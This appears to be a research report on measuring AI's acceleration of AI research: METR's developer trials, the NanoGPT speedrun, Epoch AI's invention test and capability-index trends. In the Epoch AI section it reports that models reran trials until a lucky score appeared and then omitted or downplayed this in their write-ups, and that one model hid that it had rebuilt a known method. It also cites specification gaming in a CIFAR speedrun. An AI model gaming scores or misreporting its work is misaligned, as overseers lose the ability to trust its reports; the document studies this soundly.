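Records from outside the AI companies show how much of a gain in writing code can be lost before a product is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and used the matched developer's later activity to estimate what the adopter would have done without the tool.

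Their estimates cover the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3x |

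For the same developers, an analyst could report a gain of 180% by counting commits or 30% by counting releases. Lines of code, the unit behind Anthropic's 8x figure, exaggerate the gain most. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had generally risen across four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of newly launched apps had not.

If Anthropic's extra code turned into finished research at the same rate, in logarithms, as extra lines turned into releases on GitHub, an 8x rise in code would mean only about 1.2 times as much finished research. This is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic counts only merged code, while the GitHub figures include code that may never have left a developer's own project. Researchers can also learn from unreleased code, such as a script for a single experiment. Still, the difference between 1.2x and 2.83x shows how much the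 estimate depends on how code turns into results.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to stages where people still do the work, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which implies that the two are strong complements. Kwa's σ measures something slightly different, but 0.25 is well below his minimum of 0.5. In his model, a σ of 0.25 would require Anthropic's coding to be about 270 times as fast as before and to take only 1.5% of staff time. Those figures aren't believable, so either Anthropic has fewer bottlenecks than the average developer on GitHub, or much of its extra code is worth less than the old code.

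Company records also point to code review as a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, but the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes more often.

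Anthropic has the same problem to some degree. It reports that human review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and it now has Claude check every proposed change before it can be merged. If automated review removes the bottleneck, more of the extra code could turn into results than did at ordinary firms. But automated review would also make merged code a poorer measure of progress, because people would have reviewed less of the code to decide whether it was worth having.

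## Randomised trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, people do some tasks without AI, whereas survey respondents have to imagine doing so. Nobody can observe how long the same task takes both with and without AI. But if a coin toss decides which tasks get AI, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard on average. The average time without AI is then a fair estimate of how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without it. If people chose for themselves, they would use AI where they expected it to help, and the comparison would mix AI's effect with differences between the tasks.

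The comparison covers only the work that the experimenters assign, which is usually a few hours of one person's time. A developer working without AI still benefits from software that other people wrote with it. The trial also doesn't change how many chips the employer has, which projects it pursues or how long its experiments run. The result is therefore evidence about researcher uplift on one kind of task, and one would still have to convert it into an effect on progress. For ordinary programming, the no-AI and limited-AI baselines are almost the same, because someone fixing a bug doesn't need to generate training data or distil a model.

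### METR's early-2025 trial

In the best-known trial, which ran from February to June 2025, METR recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects to which they already contributed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

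The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Because they had described each task before the toss, splitting the work into more pieces or producing longer code with AI couldn't inflate the result. Trials that count lines of code or pull requests don't have this protection, and these developers did write more code when they could use AI.

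On the AI tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, though METR allowed search engines, some of which run AI in the background. Screen recordings showed three cases of cheating in 54 tasks, and developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the tasks where they could have. Both would bring AI's measured effect somewhat closer to zero.

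Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers. The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8), but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed (1/1.19), so they overestimated its effect on speed by a factor of about 1.5. They were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so they seem to have misjudged AI in particular and not their work in general.

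The raw averages showed a larger slowdown of 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%. Random assignment makes groups equal only on average, and 246 tasks weren't enough to make the difference negligible.

Recordings of the developers' screens suggest where the time went. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

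- the developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI was unreliable
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects

Several of these factors would matter less in other settings, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. Research at an AI company probably falls in between, because the main codebase is large and familiar to its staff, but scripts for single experiments are often new and short.

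A single trial may also be less conclusive than its confidence interval suggests. The LessWrong post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials would find if AI's effect varied between settings as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The 95% range runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more, and the probability that AI slows people down is between 66% and 79%. This range depends on how well the comparison with other fields holds, but it's a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to other workplaces, let alone to today's models. The trial's more lasting result is that people badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

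### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and they submitted more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the data gave an unreliable measure of AI's effect.

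| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| From August 2025: 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| From August 2025: 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The later estimates point to a speed-up, although both intervals are also consistent with no effect. Most of the problems METR found would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

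The main problem was that more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. These were probably the people who expected the most from AI, so the trial lost the developers likely to show the largest gains.

According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each either way, and ten more that each take ten hours by hand but one hour with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 30, a fourfold speed-up. If the developer withholds five of the second group, AI cuts the total from 70 hours to 25, and the measured speed-up is only 2.8x. If the developer withholds all ten, the measured speed-up disappears.

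METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. This is only partly reassuring because, as the example shows, a few tasks can account for most of the time saved. However, the developer might never have done some of the withheld tasks by hand, so AI would not have saved all of that time.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but lower pay also gives people less reason to put up with working without AI. The cut therefore probably made both kinds of selection worse, which would again reduce the measured speed-up. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some of the change in results could come from who was willing to work for $50.

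Some developers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest, the finished tasks would underestimate how long work takes without AI, and therefore how much time AI saves.

The bias from running several agents at once could go either way. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the developer spends 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and works on something else for the 45 minutes the agent is running. A developer who records the full hour will show no speed-up, and one who records 15 minutes will show a fourfold speed-up. The fourfold figure is a better measure of labour, but it may leave out time lost switching between tasks. Differences in quality could also bias the estimate in either direction.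 For example, the trial overstated AI's benefit if developers wrote fewer tests when they used it.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's effect. It also believes, partly from conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the acceleration from recent models "material" but the trial method "now unreliable". Both judgements are reasonable, because the evidence that the effect had become positive is stronger than the evidence about its size. The method also becomes less reliable as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it and participants will withhold more tasks.

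One remedy METR considered is to assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. The results would also be noisier, because each developer's work with AI could no longer be compared with their own work without it. Another option is a short, intensive experiment with higher pay.

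*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, suggests timing people who use AI on tasks whose completion time without AI has been estimated. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours of work for a programmer in 2022. If people with the latest AI average one hour on each of 50 tasks, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. This is cheap because nobody has to work without AI, but the baseline is again an estimate rather than a measurement. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the measured speed-up on that task is twice what it should be. The error cancels when one compares two models on the same task, because both results use the same 80 hours.

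### Comparing one model with another

METR's latest trial drops the no-AI group and only compares models. In this pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.) With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

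This design avoids most of the problems of the August 2025 trial. Participants have less reason to refuse because everyone gets a capable AI system, and they can't withhold tasks because there is only one. The score is the script's running time, so a difference in quality affects the result. Measuring active human time also helps clarify what to record when an agent works alone.

The drawback is that the 1.8x measures only the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. It would be the same whether Opus 4.6 had made people three times as fast as working by hand or had not helped at all. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff gave a median uplift of 2x for Opus 4.6. Multiplying the two figures to get 3.6x for Fable 5 has no clear meaning, because the survey asked about people's whole jobs and the pilot tested a single task. Linking the figures properly, as with different reference years, would require a trial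 of Opus 4.6 against no AI on the same task, and researchers would have to persuade people to work without AI.

A ratio of times can also mislead about how much the results differ. Suppose the script originally takes 100 minutes to run and the Opus 4.6 group reduces this to 40 after eight hours of work. The Fable 5 group reaches 40 minutes after 4.4 hours, but has already used up the easy improvements and gets only to 36 by the end. The speed-up is 1.8x, yet the final script is only 1.1 times as fast. Both figures are correct. The 1.8x is closer to researcher uplift, but it depends on the chosen target and might have been quite different if the trial had lasted two hours or twenty.

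Knowing how each model performs alone would also help. If Fable 5 could match the older model's eight-hour result without human help, the active human time would be close to zero and the speed-up almost unlimited. The task would then measure what the model can do by itself, which researchers can study more simply by comparing AI agents with past human records.

Optimising a script is real research engineering, but it has a clear goal and a score participants can check as they go. People doing open-ended research also have to decide what is worth trying, and AI may help less with that. They also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks easier, and a trial with a fixed task can't measure that change. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. It shows that the three can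 differ substantially.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 30 hours a week on analysis and ten hours making ten charts. AI makes charts ten times as fast but doesn't help with analysis. The old week's work would now take 31 hours, an uplift of 1.3x. But suppose the researcher still spends ten hours on charts and now makes 100 of them. That week's work would take 130 hours by hand, an uplift of 3.25x. If the researcher uses their time well, the gain in value lies between these figures. It is at least 1.3x because the researcher could have done 1.3 times as much of everything but preferred the extra charts. It is at most 3.25x because someone with 130 hours to work by hand could have found a better use for the time than making 100 charts. A trial that uses only tasks from before AI would tend to give the lower figure.

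### A trial inside a laboratory

No published trial has measured a whole laboratory's progress under the limited-AI baseline. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered a whole company, but it was not an experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company could run a proper trial, for example with the following design.

Suppose a laboratory has 40 research teams and draws lots to choose 20 that will work under the limited-AI baseline for six months. These teams may use models as data generators, teachers, graders and experimental subjects, but not for research work. Someone would have to check how the teams use the models, rather than just remove their access, because a team is allowed to have a model write 10,000 algebra solutions but not to have it fix the script that requests them.

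Every team gets the same quota of chips per researcher, and the 20 teams with AI have to run their assistants within that quota. If all 40 teams shared one queue, those with AI would probably submit more experiments and make the others wait longer. The teams without AI would fall behind partly because of the queue, and the trial would overstate AI's benefit.

At the end, separate evaluators test each team's improvements in a standard training run and measure how much compute the improvements save. The ratio of the two groups' average rates of progress is an estimate of the progress multiplier. With only 40 teams, the estimate would be imprecise. If progress typically varies by a factor of two between teams in the same group, a measured multiplier of 1.5x would have a 95% interval from just under 1x to about 2.3x. Halving the width of that interval on a logarithmic scale would take four times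 as many teams.

Shared code would cause a more serious problem. Suppose teams with AI make 12 units of progress from their own work and teams without it make 8, a true multiplier of 1.5. If each group also adopts half of what the other discovers, the totals become 16 and 14, and the apparent multiplier drops to 1.14. Crediting each improvement to the team that found it would help, unless a borrowed tool also speeds up the borrower's own research. The laboratory could give the two groups completely separate code and meetings, but each would then lose the other's discoveries. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance in various fields, and list this kind of interference among the main difficulties.

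Even with no separation, the trial would slow the laboratory down. If the half working without AI makes 8 units of progress when it could have made 12, the average falls to 10, so the laboratory makes five months' worth of progress in six months. If AI actually doubled progress, the laboratory would lose a month and a half. It might also lose staff, since researchers who dislike working without AI could move to another team or company. If these were the people who relied on AI most, the trial would have the same selection problem as METR's. The remaining staff might be out of practice at working without AI, so the company should probably ignore the first few weeks of results.

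Six months may also be too short. A small test can show whether a method saves compute at that scale, but some of the most valuable methods save proportionally more as training runs grow. The company might not learn how much such a method is worth until its next large run, many months after the team discovered it. By then, newer AI systems would have replaced the ones in the trial. The company could give the AI teams new models as they appear, but the trial would then measure a mixture of systems. Keeping the teams on one version would give a clearer result, but for a model no longer in use elsewhere.

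Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts as a possible solution to such problems. When a laboratory has a new model ready for internal use, it could randomly choose which teams get it first and give it to the rest two months later. Nobody would lose a tool they already had, so staff would have little reason to object and the company would lose much less progress. Like METR's pilot, this would compare one model with the next, but on real research instead of a single task. Two months is long enough to see differences in how many experiments teams finish, and perhaps in small-scale efficiency gains, but not to see how those differences affect the company's next major model.

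## Human research records on fixed problems

Even if few people will now work without AI in a trial, people have already worked on some problems without it and left a dated record of each improvement. Researchers can give an AI system the same problem and compare its progress with what people achieved and the resources they used.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-studied record comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants train a small language model, originally with 124 million parameters, until its prediction error on a fixed sample of web text reaches a set level. All code runs on the same type of machine, with eight H100 chips, and the shortest training time wins. Contestants can change almost anything about the method, and each record builds on the published code of the one before.

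By March 2026, contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speed-up. There were 36 contributors in all. In April, METR sorted the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave about 21x. Speed-ups multiply, so deeper ideas supplied the remaining 1.5x.

One shallow contribution switched the code to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for the part of a Transformer that relates words to each other. The switch made training 30% faster and took little originality, though the tool itself was sophisticated. A deep contribution, paired-head attention, changed how that same part of the network works. Its inventor tried some 30 ideas over about three days of a Christmas break, and this was the one that worked, saving 3.1%. The contest also produced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network during training, which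 the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

An AI system that replaced every contestant would still have relied on other people's research. These figures might suggest that a system limited to shallow ideas could have produced most of the speed-up, but many of the ideas were shallow only because somebody outside the contest had already done the hard part. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7x speed-up. METR later estimated that a 1% gain took about two hours of work if the idea was borrowed and roughly eight times as long if it was original.

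### How AI use contaminates the record

By April 2026, the contest's official history credited four records to AI systems, each jointly with a human contributor. METR judged none of them to be deep. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Nobody published the number of failed attempts behind these records or the amount of computing used.

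The history shows AI use only when contestants report it, and many programmers now use AI without mentioning it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a study for METR, suggests that unreported AI use could explain why records fell faster in late 2025 and early 2026. If so, the later part of the "human" record reflects what people achieved with AI's help.

Using records set with AI's help as the human baseline makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a 1% gain takes contestants 16 hours with AI and 24 without it. At $150 an hour, the gain costs $2,400 with AI and $3,600 without. An AI system that finds the same gain for $2,400 then appears no cheaper than a person, although it costs a third less than a person working without AI. Even the 2024 records don't give a strict no-AI baseline, because contestants already had that year's coding assistants.

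Starting from an older record creates a different problem, because models may have been trained on text describing later improvements. METR first started AI agents from a record set in November 2024. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one. METR then moved the starting point to record 78, from March 2026, and checked that no model had information about later records. But AI systems had contributed to the code by then, so it already included some of the improvements that AI finds easily.

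### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR used the contest to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets and the human at larger ones.

The first step is to record what the agent spends. METR tested six models, giving each up to $10,000 and five days. The money covered both the model and its experiments, with experiments taking 70% to 90% of it in most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in the reruns.

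The second step is to estimate what people pay for progress. Two contestants who had set 25 of the records estimated how long they had spent on six of them. Their estimates totaled about 140 hours for gains adding up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, and scaled its answers up because they were too low on those six. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR left out the cost of chips because the two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them in total.

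METR then plotted improvement against spending. The human line is straight, rising 1% for every $2,500. An agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens. The curve for Claude Opus 4.8 met the human line at $3,300, where either would have gained about 1.3%. By $10,000, a person would have gained about 4% and the agent about 1.5%.

GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, and the two oldest models had horizons of zero. METR's preliminary range was therefore about $0 to $3,000, after more than $10,000 of spending. For comparison, METR valued all the human work on the contest up to April 2026 at about $250,000.

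Even if an agent is better value than a person for the first $3,300, a company can't keep getting that value by running it again. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and the first run finds most of them. People can still find other kinds, so the price of human progress barely changes.

The horizon depends heavily on the estimated human price, which METR considers very uncertain:

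| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The top row is low because people at that price overtake the agents almost immediately. The $14,400 is more than METR spent on any run, because at $10,000 per 1% the agent was still ahead when its budget ran out.

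Some of the agents' gains were also less valuable than human ones. The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' work, described it as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and would have accepted the changes behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the network just before the error reached its target, a trick so specific to this contest that it would probably fail elsewhere.

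A fixed price for each 1% improvement by humans also assumes that human progress is steady. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, October 2026) reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on short sequences of text. At METR's price of $2,500 for each successive 1%, that improvement would cost about $440,000, or nearly 3,000 hours of work. One contributor is unlikely to have spent that long on it. METR's price may be reasonable for a period of small improvements, but it is a poor estimate of what a new idea costs.

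### Starting further from the frontier

AI does much better when there is more left to find. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents began with a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. They had no internet access but knew that a better method existed.

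Claude Fable 5's best run reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. It had closed about 41% in the first day. The best runs from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 54% and 36%, respectively. A typical run from any of these models would do worse.

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, whereas METR's agents gained at most about 1.5%. Fable 5 is a newer model, but the starting points also differ greatly. METR's agents started from code that people had been refining for almost two years, while Prime Intellect's started from code that known methods could already improve by hundreds of steps. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes resembled published ones, which the models could have learned in training even though they couldn't look them up.

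Prime Intellect found that most models had similar ideas and that the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or mistook a crash caused by their own bug for a failure of the idea. Stronger models repeated tests that had borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after the method had changed. This care is useful in any research, so it may indicate what the models could do on other problems better than the number of steps they saved does.

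Any contest with a fixed score also rewards exploiting the rules. Another well-known speedrun times how quickly a program can train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on it. The time claimed for Fable, 1.828 seconds, would beat the official record, but according to Cunningham and Rush, the contest has not recognised it and there are doubts about whether the program followed the spirit of the rules.

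### Inventing a method the model has not seen

Epoch AI tried to distinguish invention from recall by comparing AI models' work with a research paper published too recently for the models to have read. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). It then compared their gains with SDPO's.

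Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol copied. Fable 5 reached only 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026), which is effectively no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, the models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, although they noted in their transcripts that this would inflate the score. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only briefly. Researchers had to check everything, as would a company using these models, and a comparison of scores alone doesn't account for that work.

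Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored higher, but their results aren't comparable to Sol's 15% because their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both recalled details of it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name but didn't mention SDPO in its account. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. The newer models' higher scores could therefore reflect a better ability to invent methods or only recall of an existing one.

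The newer models do provide evidence about a different skill, carrying out a known idea. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so this was still difficult for them. To test invention again, Epoch AI will need a new paper for each generation of models.

The human baseline also has a selection bias, because Epoch AI chose a paper that reported a success, and many human projects fail and never become papers. If ten research teams had received the same task and 3,000 hours, most might also have fallen well short of SDPO. Models that reach 15% of a published success could therefore be closer to the average team than the figure suggests. Measuring this would require giving the task to several human teams, and no such result exists.

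### Public series of discoveries

For their August 2026 study, Cunningham and Rush collected public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether the pace had changed since about January 2026. They included discoveries by people, by AI and by both together, so the results also reflect any help that people got from AI.

The discovery of software vulnerabilities sped up sharply in 2026. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had 9 reported vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, although attacks often come months after a discovery. People also spent far more on the search. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in access to one of its models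 for finding and fixing such flaws. Some of the increase therefore reflects a larger effort, and a laboratory that spent the same money on human experts would also have found more vulnerabilities.

In mathematics, the evidence in August was weaker. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July, but a count of papers is weak evidence of their value. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The evidence has been stronger since November, when a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which appears on several of those lists.

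Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of their seven series on algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at about its usual rate, and none of its gains in playing strength came from a change credited to AI. This puzzled them because AI systems had beaten human results on many individual optimisation problems.

Two of the seven series have since dropped sharply. The NanoGPT record fell to 6.7 seconds in October. The other series is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work needed to multiply two very large grids of numbers (matrices) grows with their size. Six human improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value from 2.3737 to 2.3713. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof from OpenAI that the value is exactly 2.25. That drop is about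 fifty times as large as the six human ones combined. It does not necessarily make AI training faster, since the result concerns enormous matrices, but the series no longer supports the conclusion that AI has had no effect on progress in algorithms.

Public records may also miss work inside the leading companies, which have little reason to publish methods that save them compute. Anthropic has deliberately limited how much Fable 5 helps outsiders develop frontier language models. Contestants who rely on public models may therefore get less help than Anthropic's own staff.

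### Replacing researchers and helping them

The expenditure horizon and Epoch AI's test both measure how well AI can replace people on a small, clearly defined problem, which can differ widely from researcher uplift. For one NanoGPT record, a contestant spent about 20 hours looking for an idea and up to five more adjusting settings. An AI system that could only adjust settings would not have found the idea by itself, but it would have made the contestant up to 1.25 times as fast. Another record took 16 hours, almost all spent on settings, so the same system could have saved nearly all of that time.

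METR would like to add a third curve to its graph, for people working with AI. If they used AI well, they would do at least as well as people or AI alone, though METR's first trial shows that people don't always use it well. Drawing that curve would require an experiment comparing people working with and without AI, and METR's fixed-task pilot had no group working without it.

Like the script in that pilot, the speedrun has a clear goal and a score, and a full test takes less than two minutes, so it is unusually easy for AI to be useful there. A method that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, although some methods, such as Muon, have carried over to larger models.

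Labour matters more in the contest as well. One of the two contestants METR interviewed said that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute", and had spent about $170 on chips for each record. The average record in the interviews took 24 hours of work, worth $3,600, so labour made up around 95% of the cost. If labour's effect on progress matches its share of the cost, contestants working four times as fast would break records about 3.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula for a leading company, where experiments use far more compute, gives only a 2.1x speedup for the same gain in labour.

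## Comparison with the earlier pace of progress

The NanoGPT contest provides a record of human progress on one small problem, while a company's own history covers all of its research. To use that history as a baseline, an analyst picks a period when AI did little of the research, fits a trend line to the company's progress in that period and extends the line to the present. The extended line is the counterfactual, and any progress above it counts as acceleration.

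Suppose a company's best models gained 10 points a year on some scale until the end of 2024, when the leading model scored 130. At that pace, its best model would score 150 at the end of 2026. If it scores 160 instead, the company has gained 30 points in two years rather than 20, so its pace has been 1.5 times the earlier one. This comparison doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and it covers the whole company instead of one task. But chips, hiring and luck also affect the scores, so the 1.5 doesn't measure how much AI contributed.

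### Building a capabilities index

The scale has to work for several years. A single benchmark rarely does, because a test that was too hard for every model in 2023 may be too easy for all of them in 2026. A capabilities index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. The calculation gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. The expected score is

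score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))).

A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. The index can compare two models evaluated on different tests, as long as results from other models connect those tests. AECI is Anthropic's version of the index and includes models the company hasn't released.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and models at 160, 170 and 180 should score 73%, 88% and 95%. Moving from 170 to 180 raises the score by only seven percentage points, so small scoring errors matter more near the top. An error of two percentage points changes the estimated capability by about 0.8 points for the model at 150 and by roughly 4 to 6 points for the model at 180. Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem only if enough of them are still hard.

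Progress on an index is "twice as fast" when the score rises by twice as many points a year, but this comparison is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Suppose a company's models score 120, 135, 150 and 180 at the end of four successive years. The score rises by 15 points in each of the first two intervals and by 30 in the last. If two points above 150 represent as much progress as one point below it, the pace was constant. Adjusting the scale to reflect this would leave the models in the same order, so we can't use their order to tell which scale is right.

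According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, steady growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task models can complete. If so, a company whose ECI rises twice as fast should also see its models' time horizon double in half the time.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used AECI to look for acceleration by fitting a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The slope was about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards and scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual scatter.

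One model scoring 5.8 points above the old trend is compatible with very different accelerations, depending on when the acceleration began. If it began with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic gained 8.1 points when the old trend would have brought 2.3, so progress was 3.6 times as fast. If it began six months before Opus 4.6, Anthropic gained 14.9 points when the old trend would have brought 9.1, so progress was only 1.6 times as fast.

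Mythos Preview's high score is also compatible with no acceleration in research. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the Opus line. A company that trains an unusually large model will get an unusually high score even if its research is no faster than before. Its later models should then improve at the old pace, from a higher starting point. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation, since it belongs to the older tier and stayed on the older trend.

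Opus 4.7 is a weak test of whether Mythos Preview sped up research, because Opus 4.7 came out too soon to benefit much from it. dprkay expects a long delay between a model's arrival and its effect on progress, partly because training takes time and researchers need time to learn to use the model well.

Public information about compute doesn't settle the question either. One outside guess was that training Mythos Preview took around 10^27 operations. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The guess now looks too high, although "most" allows for exceptions. Mythos Preview could still have used several times as much compute as the models before it, which would be enough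 to lift it above the line.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

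METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall figure of about 2x is a broader judgement that covers well-specified tasks and also draws on non-public evidence. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

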